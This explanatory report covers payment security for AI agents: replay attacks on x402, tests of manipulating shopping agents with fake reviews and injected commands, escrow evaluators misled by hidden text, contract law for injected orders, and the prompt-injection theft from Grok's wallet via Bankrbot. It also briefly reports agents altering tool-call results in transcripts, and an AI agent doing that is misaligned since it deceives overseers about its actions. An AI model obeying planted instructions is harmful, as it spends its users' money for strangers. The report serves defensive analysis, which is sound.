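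One of the two was a replay. The facilitator's checking service didn't reserve the nonce, so an attacker could attach the same payment to many requests and all of them would pass the check. Its settlement service didn't tie each success to one new payment, so the facilitator could then accept the repeated settlement attempts, or respond in a way that merchants took for success. Waiting for the facilitator to report settlement doesn't protect the merchant then, because the report is wrong.

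The other ten free-shopping cases affect merchants that deliver after the check but before settlement. Nine facilitators accepted payments from wallets whose own code determines whether a signature is valid. An attacker can write that code to accept the signature during the check and reject it during settlement, so the payment fails after the merchant has delivered.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a merchant should deliver only after settlement, and should undo any work it has started if settlement fails. None of Coinbase's seven official server kits undid such work automatically, so a merchant that had placed an order or changed a database entry after the check would have to reverse it with its own code.

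### When an honest retry looks like an attack

Messages get lost on the internet, so well-built software repeats a request when it gets no answer. A legitimate repeat can be identical to an attacker's copy, and the server can't distinguish them using only the payment details.

Slow settlement makes the problem worse. Ling and colleagues describe what happens if a facilitator stops waiting before the blockchain confirms a transfer:

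1. The facilitator reports that the payment has failed.
2. The transfer goes through a few seconds later. The merchant has the money, but its records show an unpaid order.
3. The agent has received an error and no data, so it tries again.
4. If it sends the old payment, the blockchain rejects it because the nonce is no longer new. If it signs another payment with a new nonce, the buyer pays twice.

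The usual remedy is idempotency, meaning that repeating a request has the same effect as making it once. The server saves its answer under the payment's identifier. If the same payment arrives again for the same resource, the server returns the saved answer without repeating the work or collecting the money again. The agent should also resend its original payment until it knows that the payment has permanently failed or expired.

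Saved answers create a smaller risk, because someone who has copied the payment authorisation could use it to collect the answer. If the answer contains private data, the server needs separate proof that the request comes from the buyer.

Stantchev places a check for duplicate payments on the agent's side. The software calculates a fingerprint of each outgoing payment and, for a limited time, blocks any other payment with the same fingerprint. This may stop an agent in a loop from paying repeatedly, but it does not stop a thief who sends a copied payment from another computer.

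Retries are hard to distinguish from attacks after a blockchain transfer has failed. Wang and colleagues found that 1.99% of x402 settlement attempts on Base failed between October and December 2025. In just over half of these failures, the authorisation had already been used or cancelled. More than a million attempts failed this way, all from 57 senders. The researchers consider this pattern consistent with automated replay but acknowledge that retries or batch processing could also produce it.

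Successful replays can be even harder to find. If a server delivers 20 times but submits only one payment for settlement, the blockchain shows one normal purchase, and only the server's own records can reveal the other 19 deliveries.

### Payment taken without service

If a stranger copies a payment authorisation and submits it before the facilitator does, the buyer can pay and receive no data. Li and colleagues demonstrated this against a live service on a test network, using a payment copied from a request. The service's own attempt to settle then failed, and it sent the buyer another demand for payment.

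The attacker gains no money and pays a network fee of about one cent. A competitor might still do this to make a service look unreliable. The copy could come from any software that handles the request on its way to the server, including a logging tool.

Li and colleagues recommend letting only the buyer's chosen facilitator submit the payment, as the intermediate contract built by You and colleagues does. x402's contract for usage-based Permit2 payments already enforces this, but in their test, the contract for fixed-price ones accepted a submission from an unrelated account.

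A server could also check the blockchain for the transfer before refusing the buyer. It would then need its own record of what each payment bought, because otherwise a buyer could use the same transfer to claim repeated deliveries.

### The condition that prevents replay

Li and colleagues prove that a server can rule out replay if it does three things. It must claim the payment identifier and the resource identifier in one atomic step before it delivers anything. It must keep that claim for a period *T*. It must also reject any payment whose timestamp differs from the current time by more than *W*, where *W* is shorter than *T*. While the claim lasts, the same payment can't buy the same resource again. Without a claim before delivery, *n* copies of a payment can produce *n* deliveries.

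The guarantee lasts only for the period *T* that the server remembers a claim, and making *T* longer than the timestamp tolerance *W* isn't always enough. Suppose *W* is 60 seconds and *T* is 90. A client dates a payment 60 seconds ahead and uses it at noon. The server forgets the claim at 12:01:30 but accepts the timestamp until 12:02:00, so a copy of the payment works during the last 30 seconds. To be safe, the server should keep the claim until it would reject the payment as expired. If timestamps can be up to *W* ahead, this means keeping the claim for more than 2*W*.

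A server that identifies payments by the exact text of the message can miss a duplicate with an extra space or a different order of fields. It should identify them by the signed contents instead, such as the payer's address and the nonce.

Claiming the payment and resource as a pair doesn't prevent substitution by itself. If the signed payment doesn't specify the resource, a client could use it to buy resources A, B and C once each, because each pair is new. Li and colleagues therefore also require the server to check that the signed payment specifies the requested resource. Until x402 payments include this information, a server can claim the payment identifier alone, so that each payment buys only one thing.

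The server also has to decide what to do with a claim when settlement goes wrong. Ling and colleagues propose marking each nonce as unused, pending or used, and keeping it pending until the blockchain confirms the transfer. If the payment has definitely failed, the server can release the claim and let the buyer try again. If the facilitator has only timed out, releasing the claim could allow a second delivery.

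A blockchain can occasionally drop a recent block, so a server that delivers immediately after settlement takes a small risk. For Base, Li and colleagues recommend waiting for at least three confirmations for purchases under $1 and twelve for those above $10. In their tests, three confirmations took about six seconds and twelve took about 25. A merchant selling a one-cent price history may reasonably prefer to accept the risk.

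Tracking nonces adds little delay by comparison. Ling and colleagues built a system that combined nonce tracking with spending limits and payment in instalments. None of 500 attack attempts succeeded, and the defenses added about 28 milliseconds to a typical request. The test didn't include resource substitution, and preventing that attack requires a change to the signed message.

### Which flaws have been fixed

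The known fixes cover only some of these problems:

| Flaw | Status |
|---|---|
| An approval moved to another cart in AP2 | Version 0.2 requires checks that prevent it |
| Several purchases under one AP2 open mandate | Version 0.2 forbids the agent to make them, but refusal by payment firms is optional |
| Duplicate settlement of x402 payments on Solana | x402's developers added a 120-second record of recent payments in March 2026 |
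| Duplicate settlement of x402 payments on Base and similar blockchains | Ling and colleagues have proposed an equivalent fix |
| x402 payments that don't name the resource | Both research groups have proposed a change to the signed message |
| The replay that Wang and colleagues demonstrated | The facilitator's operator was working on a fix when the audit appeared |

The Solana fix keeps its record in the memory of one running program. If a facilitator runs several copies of the program, two identical payments could reach different copies and both pass, unless the copies share a record.

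Wang and colleagues reported their findings to 14 of the 15 facilitators in January 2026. By February 6, Coinbase, PayAI and Mogami had confirmed six vulnerabilities and fixed some of them. Ling and colleagues had told Coinbase about resource substitution and duplicate settlement in November 2025, and Li and colleagues later also reported the missing resource check. Neither group describes a completed fix for the missing check, so a merchant that sells different things at the same price should add its own.

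## Can an agent be tricked into a contract, and does it bind?

A contract needs an offer, an acceptance that matches it, and terms definite enough to enforce. Courts mostly judge agreement by what a reasonable person would understand from each side's words and conduct, not by private intentions. An agent can therefore commit its principal to terms that nobody on the principal's side has read. In 2007, an English court held that insurers were bound by policies their software had issued before anyone at the companies knew of them.

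Suppose a firm's purchasing agent asks a supplier's agent for 100 boxes of printer paper. The supplier's agent offers them at $20 a box, with a link to its standard terms, and the purchasing agent accepts by sending a matching order. In a web shop, the listing is often only an invitation to order. The customer makes the offer by ordering, and the shop accepts by confirming the order.

A dishonest supplier can lie about its stock, invent a deadline, open with an inflated price so that the next one looks cheap, or bury an automatic renewal deep in the terms. The buried term may be unenforceable even if the agent clicked "accept". In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a cryptocurrency exchange relied on a clause that let it cancel trades at abnormal prices. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the clause had never become part of the contract because the exchange hadn't given its users enough notice of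 it. A supplier could argue that an agent reads all the terms in a second, but it's unclear whether a court would treat that as notice to the firm using it.

### Agents trading in a simulated market

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which language models act for both sides. A business's agent sends an order proposal with items and prices, and a customer's agent accepts it by paying. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating, at the lowest price. The researchers scored each purchase as

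*U = V × F − P*,

where *P* is the price paid, *F* is 1 if the order met every requirement and 0 if it didn't, and *V* is the value of a complete order, set at twice the average price of its items. A customer who pays $10 for a complete order worth $20 gains $10. One who pays $10 for an incomplete order loses $10.

To test manipulation, the researchers changed a business's description and counted how many of three possible payments it received:

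| Tactic | What the description contained |
|---|---|
| Authority | Invented awards and certificates |
| Social proof | Invented reviews and customer numbers |
| Fear of loss | False warnings about competitors' hygiene |
| Basic injection | A command to choose this business |
| Strong injection | A fake emergency alert that accused competitors of crimes and contamination |

The manipulation attempts barely affected Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually gave the manipulative business less than one payment on average, although the strong injection raised Gemini's average to 1.6 in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent every payment to the business that used injection. Invented awards and reviews also worked on the two small models. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better or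 worse.

A business could also gain an advantage by answering first, without lying. Agents accepted the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, but for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market it was only about 4.5 times (60% against 13.3%). They call this anchoring, but it looks more like a failure to shop around, since some agents paid before they had a second offer to compare.

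Taking the first of three equally good offers costs the customer nothing, so these percentages don't measure lost money. A separate experiment suggests that customers do lose money. When the researchers increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list brings in more poor offers early, which the agents accept, but they didn't isolate this cause.

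The experiments show that a seller's text and speed can determine who gets the contract. They don't measure how much a supplier could raise the price through hard bargaining, or whether agents notice a harmful clause in long terms. The agents also had no memory of earlier deals, so the experiments don't test what happens when a supplier tries different tactics on the same purchasing agent every week, as a real one could.

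### Escrow for work between agents

When one agent hires another to write a report, the client may pay first and receive nothing, or the provider may deliver first and not get paid. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a draft Ethereum standard in which a program on the blockchain holds the client's money until the job is settled. The client creates and funds the job, the provider does the work, and an evaluator decides whether the provider gets paid. The evaluator can be another agent, a program that runs a fixed test, or the client itself.

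| State of the job | What has happened | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The client has created the job | The parties set a price, and the client funds the job or cancels it |
| Funded | The client's money is in escrow | The provider submits work, or the evaluator rejects the job |
| Submitted | The provider has recorded a reference to the finished work | The evaluator approves or rejects it |
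| Completed | The provider has the money, minus any fees | Nothing |
| Rejected | The client has any escrowed money back | Nothing |
| Expired | The deadline has passed and the client has the money back | Nothing |

Once a funded or submitted job passes its deadline, anyone can trigger the refund. Before that, the client can't take the money back alone, which protects a provider who has started work. Both sides then depend on the evaluator, and the standard offers no appeal. For a report that costs $100, this could go wrong in several ways:

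| Problem with the evaluator | Result | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| It colludes with the provider | It approves an empty file and shares the $100 | Client |
| It colludes with the client, or is the client | The client reads the report, the evaluator rejects it, and the client gets the $100 back | Provider |
| Hidden text in the report misleads it | It approves a bad report | Client |
| It never responds | The deadline passes and the client gets a refund despite the finished work | Provider |

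The reference code that Crapis and colleagues publish as a model for developers can pay the evaluator a percentage of the price, but only for an approval. At 5%, an evaluator would earn $5 for approving the report and nothing for rejecting it, although both decisions take the same work. This gives even an honest evaluator a reason to approve a borderline report.

The reference code also omits a price check that the written standard requires. Under the standard, the client states the expected price when it funds the job, and the payment fails if the price has changed. The code lets the provider set the price, so without this check a provider could agree to $50, then raise the price to $80 just before the client's payment goes through. The contract would take the $80 if the client had allowed it to draw that much. A client can prevent this by allowing the contract to draw exactly $50.

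These failures follow from the rules and the code, but how often they happen is unknown. Mao and colleagues describe ERC-8183 as a draft with limited use in early 2026, mostly on Virtuals, a platform for trading and running AI agents. Participants in the *ERC-8183* discussion thread report that a job on a test network went from submission to approval. This shows that the mechanism runs, but it doesn't show that evaluators can withstand a bribe or a misleading report. The risk from hidden text is inferred from tests on other agents that read untrusted material.

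One participant in the *ERC-8183* thread proposes that evaluators deposit a stake, which they lose for bad decisions, and that the system assign them at random so that a client can't choose a friend. For the stake to deter a bribe,

*p × S > G*,

where *S* is the stake, *G* the evaluator's gain from cheating and *p* the chance of getting caught. If one cheat in four gets caught, a $100 bribe calls for a stake of more than $400. Somebody also has to determine that the evaluator decided wrongly, which is the kind of dispute that the standard leaves out. And a stake won't help an honest evaluator notice hidden text. If most evaluators run the same model, the same text could fool whichever one the system picks.

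### Whose act is it?

The main US statute on this question is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comments extend this to anything the person's software does as a tool. The comments include the example of a computer that orders goods when stock runs low. The intention to contract comes from programming and using the machine.

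An order can be attributed to a firm without being enforceable against it. The Act leaves questions about terms, mistake and fraud to ordinary contract law, which may give the firm grounds to escape the contract.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) takes a similar approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a 2024 template that binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. UNCITRAL's accompanying guide (2025) suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. An action remains attributable even if its outcome was unexpected. Any claim against the company that supplied the agent falls under other law.

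Article 8, which countries may leave out, gives the agent's user a way to escape. The other party can't rely on an automated action if two conditions hold:

- The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

UNCITRAL intends the article to cover programming errors, interference by third parties, and systems that work as designed but produce a surprising result.

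A business is also responsible for what its own software tells customers. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found negligent misrepresentation and awarded the passenger about C$812. The decision came from a small-claims body and doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned bad information from a seller, not a purchase by a buyer's agent. But it would help a buyer whose supplier blames a false statement on its AI sales agent.

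### What happened in *Quoine v B2C2*

*Quoine v B2C2* is the fullest judicial treatment of a mistake between trading programs. B2C2 traded on Quoine's exchange with software that used a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it lacked market data. In April 2017, a fault at the exchange stopped the flow of new orders. The exchange's system then bought ether for two other customers at the best available price, B2C2's preset one. The programs made 13 trades at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled them the next day, and B2C2 sued.

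Quoine argued that the two customers had made a mistake and that B2C2 couldn't hold them to the contracts. Under Singapore law, one party's mistake can make a contract void if it concerns a fundamental term and the other party actually knew of it. Deliberately ignoring an obvious mistake counts as knowing. A court may also set a contract aside if the other party should have known of the mistake and took unfair advantage of it.

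The programs had traded without anyone watching, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew from when he wrote the software until the trades took place. He had chosen the preset price mainly to protect B2C2 and had not planned to exploit anyone's error. The majority also held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the trades. The contracts stood, and Quoine was liable for cancelling them.

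Judge Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would think of a trade at 250 times the market rate. B2C2's programmer had written to the exchange the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". On his view, the customers should have been able to undo the trades.

The majority's reasoning concerned deterministic programs. Nobody can tell from a language model's instructions exactly what it will order, so what the developer knew when writing them may reveal much less about a particular purchase. But the majority also considered software designed to exploit other people's mistakes. The designer of such software has the necessary knowledge, even if the mistake happens much later.

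### An order for 1,000 boxes instead of 100

Suppose the firm tells its purchasing agent to order 100 boxes of paper at $20 each. The supplier's product page contains text, invisible to people, that makes the agent order 1,000 boxes instead. The supplier's system confirms the order for $20,000 and ships it. The firm has a $25,000 credit limit with the supplier, and its past orders were for 80 to 120 boxes.

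The supplier can argue that a contract exists because the firm chose to buy through software, the order came from the firm's account, and the law doesn't require human review. It can add that the firm could have limited its agent to 200 boxes but didn't. These points are reasonable, and together they probably show that the order counts as the firm's act.

**Authority.** If the purchaser were an employee, the firm would first argue that the employee had no permission to buy 1,000 boxes. Actual authority depends on what the principal allowed, which here was 100 boxes. Apparent authority can still bind a principal if the principal's own conduct leads the other side to reasonably believe that the purchaser has permission. The account and its credit limit could support that belief, but a supplier that caused the excess can't reasonably believe that the firm authorised it.

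These rules may not apply to software. UNCITRAL regards automated systems as tools without a will or legal personality, and a tool can't exceed its authority as an employee can. This favours the supplier, because an order from a tool is the firm's own order. The firm would reply that it shouldn't have less protection against a supplier's trick just because it used software instead of a clerk. If the court accepts the supplier's view, the firm has to rely on mistake or fraud.

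**Mistake.** The knowledge test in *Quoine* helps the firm, because the supplier planted the text to produce an order the firm didn't want. Whether the mistake concerns a term is harder to settle and depends on how the text worked. If the text was a command that changed the quantity from 100 to 1,000, the firm can say it was mistaken about the quantity, which is a term. If the text falsely claimed that the paper was about to go out of production, the agent may have chosen to stock up. In that case the quantity was deliberate and only the reason for it was wrong. Courts in England and Singapore generally don't treat a wrong reason as a mistake that voids a contract, even if the other side knew of it.

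The supplier could also argue that nobody at the firm held a belief about this order, so nobody was mistaken. The firm can answer that it told the agent to order 100 boxes and expected it to do so. The majority in *Quoine* held traders to what their programs did within their programmed limits. An order for 1,000 boxes exceeds the limit in the firm's prompt, but it is unsettled whether a sentence in a prompt counts as a programmed limit.

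A false claim about production fits fraud better than mistake. The firm would normally have to show that the supplier knowingly made a false statement to induce the order, and that the firm relied on it and suffered a loss. If the supplier treats the agent's acceptance as the firm's, it can hardly argue that the statement deceived nobody because no person read it. Fraud is harder to argue when the injected text is a bare command, because an instruction to order 1,000 boxes is neither true nor false. The firm would have to argue that disguising the command as ordinary product information was itself deceptive, or rely on mistake instead. Because the two kinds of injected text call for different arguments, the firm would sensibly plead both fraud and mistake.

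The uniform Act has a rule on errors, which the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 10* repeats. An individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's software can sometimes withdraw, but the official comments limit this to human errors, so it doesn't cover a mistake by the firm's agent. Another part of the rule applies if the parties agreed on a procedure for catching errors. Suppose they had agreed to double-check any order more than twice the usual size, and the supplier skipped its check. The firm could cancel the order if it had followed the procedure itself and the supplier's check would have caught the error.

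That rule covers only changes and errors in transmission, and the supplier would say that its system received exactly what the agent sent. The firm could point to an example in the official comments, in which a buyer orders 100 widgets and the buyer's own system changes the number to 1,000. It is debatable whether an agent that makes a bad decision has "changed" an order in this sense.

The firm has the better case against this supplier, provided it can prove where the text came from. It should save a copy of the page as the agent received it, because the supplier can delete the text in seconds. It should also object as soon as it discovers the order and offer to return the boxes. If the firm uses them, the supplier can argue that the firm has accepted the purchase.

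### If the supplier is innocent

The firm's position is much weaker if a stranger planted the text, for example in a review on a marketplace, and the supplier knew nothing about it:

| Issue | The supplier planted the text | A stranger planted it |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority to buy 1,000 boxes | None | None |
| Apparent authority | Very unlikely | Possible, if the account and past dealings made the order believable |
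| Mistake | Good argument if it concerns the quantity | Weak unless the supplier noticed or ignored the obvious |
| Fraud by the supplier | Good argument, especially for a false statement | None |
| Article 8 of the Model Law, where enacted | The supplier can't rely on the order | Depends on whether the supplier should have recognised the error |

The dispute would then depend on how strange the order looked. An order for ten times the usual amount might be suspicious from a small office but not from a wholesaler. If only software saw the order, the majority's approach in *Quoine* favours the supplier, whose programmers had no reason to expect this error. Judge Mance's approach favours the firm if a reasonable supplier would have recognised the mistake on seeing the order. If the payment has already gone through, payment law partly determines who gets the money back.

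Firms that trade regularly can settle much of this in advance. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, offer draft clauses for the purpose, because they expect legislation to take time. The European Law Institute has not yet adopted the draft. Its basic rule is that whoever uses an automated system bears the legal effects of its actions, with an exception for unexpected outcomes. The parties can choose among three definitions:

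| An outcome is unexpected if it | Effect on the order for 1,000 boxes |
|---|---|
| Falls outside the limits or purposes in the contract | The firm escapes if the contract caps orders at, say, 200 boxes |
| Was not reasonable for the parties to expect | The firm has a good argument, given its past orders |
| Deviates from the limits or goals that the user set in accordance with the contract | The firm escapes if it had set the agent's limit at 100 |

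The third definition is risky for an honest supplier, which usually can't see the buyer's settings and could ship 1,000 boxes before learning of the limit. Both sides can see a cap in the contract, and the supplier's software can check each order against it. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner also offer a version in which the user must object promptly or remain bound. Under that version, a firm that didn't count the boxes until the end of the month might have to pay for all 1,000.

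## What has gone wrong in real use?

The best-documented cases all involve cryptocurrency, and the three largest had different causes:

| Case | Money involved | Main failure | Who established the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok and Bankrbot, May 2026 | Tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000, mostly returned | Excess authority, which an attacker used through injected text | Bankr and the public blockchain record. Journalists reconstructed the attack from posts |
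| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | Tokens worth $250,000 to $442,000 on paper | Plain error | The agent's developer and the public blockchain record |
| Binance, October 2026 | About $6.34 billion, of which partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion | Ordinary account compromise, with help from a hijacked AI tool | Binance. The FBI named the attackers |

### The theft from Grok's wallet

Bankrbot is a trading agent made by the company Bankr. Users can tag it in a post on the social network X and ask it in plain English to send tokens. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the agent, including the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. Grok replies publicly to strangers' questions, so a stranger could spend from its wallet by getting it to post a request for Bankrbot to send tokens.

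Someone did this in May 2026. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the attack reportedly went as follows:

1. Grok's wallet held a Bankr Club membership in the form of an NFT, a unique blockchain token. The membership raised what the wallet was allowed to transfer.
2. The attacker posted a message in Morse code for Grok to translate.
3. Grok posted the translation, which tagged Bankrbot and asked it to send 3 billion DRB, a small cryptocurrency.
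4. Bankrbot treated the post as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens to the attacker.

Bankr's developer, who goes by 0xDeployer, said that 80% of the funds came back and that the DRB community would discuss the rest. CryptoSlate valued the full amount at $155,000 to $200,000, so the remaining 20% was worth $31,000 to $40,000. The recovery depended on the recipient's cooperation.

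Bankr announced the transfer and the blockchain shows it, so there is little doubt about the payment. The steps before it are less certain, because someone deleted the Morse code post before CryptoSlate could examine it. CryptoSlate writes that the attacker found the membership in the wallet, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* reports that the attacker sent it there. Anyone can send a token to a blockchain wallet without the owner's consent, so if the second version is right, an outsider could raise a wallet's limits by sending it a membership.

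OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) classifies the theft as prompt injection. That is fair, but translating a message on request is ordinary work for a chatbot. The more serious mistake was letting any text from Grok's account authorise a payment. Grok was a confused deputy, like the Tymshare compiler, because it had power over the wallet and a stranger supplied the payee.

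Bankr already knew that linking Grok to Bankrbot was risky. In March 2025, Grok had issued 17 tokens through Bankrbot, as described in OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025), and Bankr's developers responded by cutting Grok off. According to 0xDeployer, an earlier version of the agent ignored Grok's replies so that one language model couldn't pass injected commands to another. Bankr left this block out when it rewrote the agent, but has since added a stronger one.

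Bankr's documentation also describes lists of approved recipients, which could have stopped the payment. Somebody has to set up such a list, though, and Bankr had created this wallet automatically. It's unclear whether anyone at xAI thought they were responsible for protecting the wallet.

### Lobstar Wilde's accidental gift

In February 2026, Nik Pash, an engineer at OpenAI, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and the task of turning it into $1 million. Strangers then created a token named LOBSTAR and directed its fees to the agent's wallet. The agent also held 5% of the token's supply, which ForkLog describes as a gift from strangers. On paper, these tokens were worth five to nine times what Pash had put in. The agent's spending power had therefore grown greatly without Pash deciding to increase it.

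An X user called treasure David asked the agent for 4 SOL, about $300, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent all its LOBSTAR tokens, about 52.4 million of them. Rabbit values them at about $250,000 in *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens*, and Whale Alert values them at about $442,000. The recipient sold some for around $40,000. The tokens were 5% of the supply, and selling that much of a small token tends to push down its price, so neither valuation is a good guide to the cash they would have brought.

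There are several explanations for the mistake. According to Rabbit, Pash said that a session reset had wiped the agent's record of its own state. Whale Alert reports that observers blamed a decimal or interface error. The amounts fit that explanation fairly well, since a thousandth of the transfer would have been worth $250 to $442, close to what the user had requested. But the agent sent its entire holding, which a misplaced decimal point would do only by coincidence. The agent posted that it had meant to send $4. HODL FM also mentions an unconfirmed claim that somebody staged the incident. The blockchain record confirms the transfer but doesn't show which explanation is right.

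If Pash's account is correct, this was an error, not an attack. The user openly asked for a small sum and received roughly a thousand times as much. The case still partly resembles goal injection, because a stranger's post led the agent to give money away, which was not part of its task. When nothing outside the model limits a transfer, an honest mistake can lose as much money as a theft. A cap of $500 per payment would have kept the loss trivial, whatever caused the error.

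Some losses from crypto agents don't involve a misled model. HODL FM recalls an earlier incident in which an attacker got into an agent called aixbt through a compromised dashboard, which is ordinary account compromise. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* reports that Bankr had a second incident, in which an attacker accessed 14 users' wallets, and that it paused transactions and promised full reimbursement. Access to the wallets doesn't show how the attacker got in, so it would be wrong to count this as another prompt injection just because Bankr runs an AI agent.

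### Instructions planted on web pages

The Grok theft required an unusual link between two systems. Hidden instructions on ordinary web pages could affect many more people, because any shopping agent might read them. Louck and colleagues cite industry reports and academic studies of such injections against agents already in use, so attackers are evidently trying this outside the laboratory.

A planted instruction is evidence of an attempt, but nobody loses money unless an agent with access to a payment account visits the page, the model follows the instruction, and the payment gets past any limits. Someone who scans the web can count the pages but can't see what happens in shoppers' accounts. Some of the instructions may also come from researchers or pranksters.

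Microsoft counted 31 companies that planted hidden instructions to win recommendations. They weren't trying to take money, so a misled user would have no theft to report.

### What the AI tool did in the Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, attackers stole about $6.34 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Binance published its findings five days later, and Markovic (2026), in *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist*, quotes them at length:

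| Date | What happened | Part played by AI, as Binance describes it |
|---|---|---|
| June | A wallet engineer installed a tampered developer tool. Binance replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned the engineer's role and colleagues' names | None |
| September | Fake recruiters persuaded another engineer to download a coding test that contained malware | None |
| October 20 | From the second engineer's computer, the attackers took control of the computers of two wallet engineers | They used an internal Binance AI tool |
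| October 29 | With stolen credentials, the attackers ran a script that abused the service that signs Binance's wallet transactions | None |

The AI tool helped the attackers get from one computer to two others, and they reached Binance's wallets nine days later with stolen credentials. Constantin (2026) writes in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the attackers used the tool to take control of the wallets, but this timeline suggests it played a smaller role. Security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps required no AI.

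Binance refers to "compromised internal AI tooling" but doesn't explain how the tool helped the attackers. They may have fed it instructions that it should have refused, which would be goal injection. Or the tool may have had access to other engineers' machines, and the attackers used that access from the computer they already controlled. That would be excess authority, and a model that was harder to fool wouldn't necessarily have stopped them.

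The last step is relevant to agents even though no agent took it. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, reported no evidence of a leaked private key. The attackers instead used the signing service to authorise a delegation under EIP-7702, an Ethereum feature that lets an account hand some of its powers to a program. Their own program could then act for one of Binance's hot wallets (wallets connected to the internet). An agent's wallet could sign the same kind of delegation. The delegation probably explains only part of the theft, because the attackers also took 233.46 million XRP within four minutes, and XRP is on a separate blockchain from Ethereum.

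Binance promised to cover all customer losses. The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea denies this. Nearly all public information about the AI tool comes from Binance, and outside investigators may revise it. *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that the exchange has hired three security firms to review its procedures.

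On the present evidence, the Binance theft was an account compromise. Nobody had asked the AI tool to buy anything or given it a budget. The case is a good reason to restrict what internal AI tools can access, but it doesn't belong in a total of losses from agents that make payments. Including it would also make the total useless, because the Grok and Lobstar Wilde transfers together come to about 0.01% of the Binance theft, even at their highest valuations.

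### Why the cases don't give a rate

A single case can prove that a failure happens outside the laboratory, and sometimes which missing check allowed it. The Grok theft, for instance, shows that a routine rewrite can remove a working safeguard, something researchers had staged in their AP2 demonstration of the $80 camera. Estimating how often agents lose money takes more information:

*rate = k / (q × N)*,

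where *k* is the number of reported incidents, *q* the share of incidents that get reported, and *N* the number of transactions at risk. Only *k* is even roughly known.

The reporting share *q* is probably low for the attacks that are hardest to notice. A buyer who receives a mediocre camera for $49 may never learn that a better one was available at $32. A company that notices a loss may prefer to refund the customer quietly. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) point out that losses can also be hard to prove, because a user may need logs from the agent's provider, which is the party facing the claim. The agent's own records aren't always reliable either. They cite an investigation of a 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigation found that agents had altered what their tool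 calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

Checks of an agent's logs can miss failures even when the logs are accurate. Hua and colleagues built a system, intended for insurance claims, that checks an agent's recorded actions against fixed rules, such as a list of approved merchants. Across three benchmarks of general agent tasks, it found at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any. This rose to 79.8% when they changed the agents' software to record approvals and sensitive actions in a structured form. Most companies probably check their agents' logs less systematically, so they may miss more.

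The number of transactions *N* is just as uncertain. Hodge's estimates of the agent share of filtered x402 spending ranged from 0.6% to 7.5%, a factor of more than 12. If *q* could be anything from 1% to 50%, a further factor of 50, estimates of the rate could differ by a factor of about 600.

Cryptocurrency also dominates the known cases partly because its transfers are public. Anyone can spot an unusual payment on a blockchain and post about it within minutes, whereas the records of a disputed card payment stay with the bank and the merchant. The lack of well-known card cases is therefore weak evidence that cards are safer for agents.

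The same problem affects replay. None of the cases above involved it, but researchers have replayed payments against live x402 services in controlled tests. Successful replays may show up only in merchants' own records, and merchants selling data for a cent have little reason to check for them.

Known agent losses are small compared with ordinary cryptocurrency theft. Fortune (2026) reports that the analytics firm TRM Labs counted 207 attacks in six months of 2026, with losses of about $972 million. The Grok and Lobstar Wilde transfers together would be less than 0.1% of that sum. Agent losses may be small mainly because few agents hold much money, rather than because agents are safe.

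Card issuers may be the first to have a usable measure of how often agent purchases go wrong. A bank that receives AP2's signal for agent purchases could compare their dispute rate with the rate for purchases people made themselves. This would miss bad purchases that cardholders never disputed.

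## What belongs in a threat model for an agent that pays?

The Grok theft depended on a connection between two systems that let a stranger's text reach a wallet. Developers use a threat model to look for such connections before an attacker finds them. It is a written analysis with five parts, which for the camera purchase might start like this:

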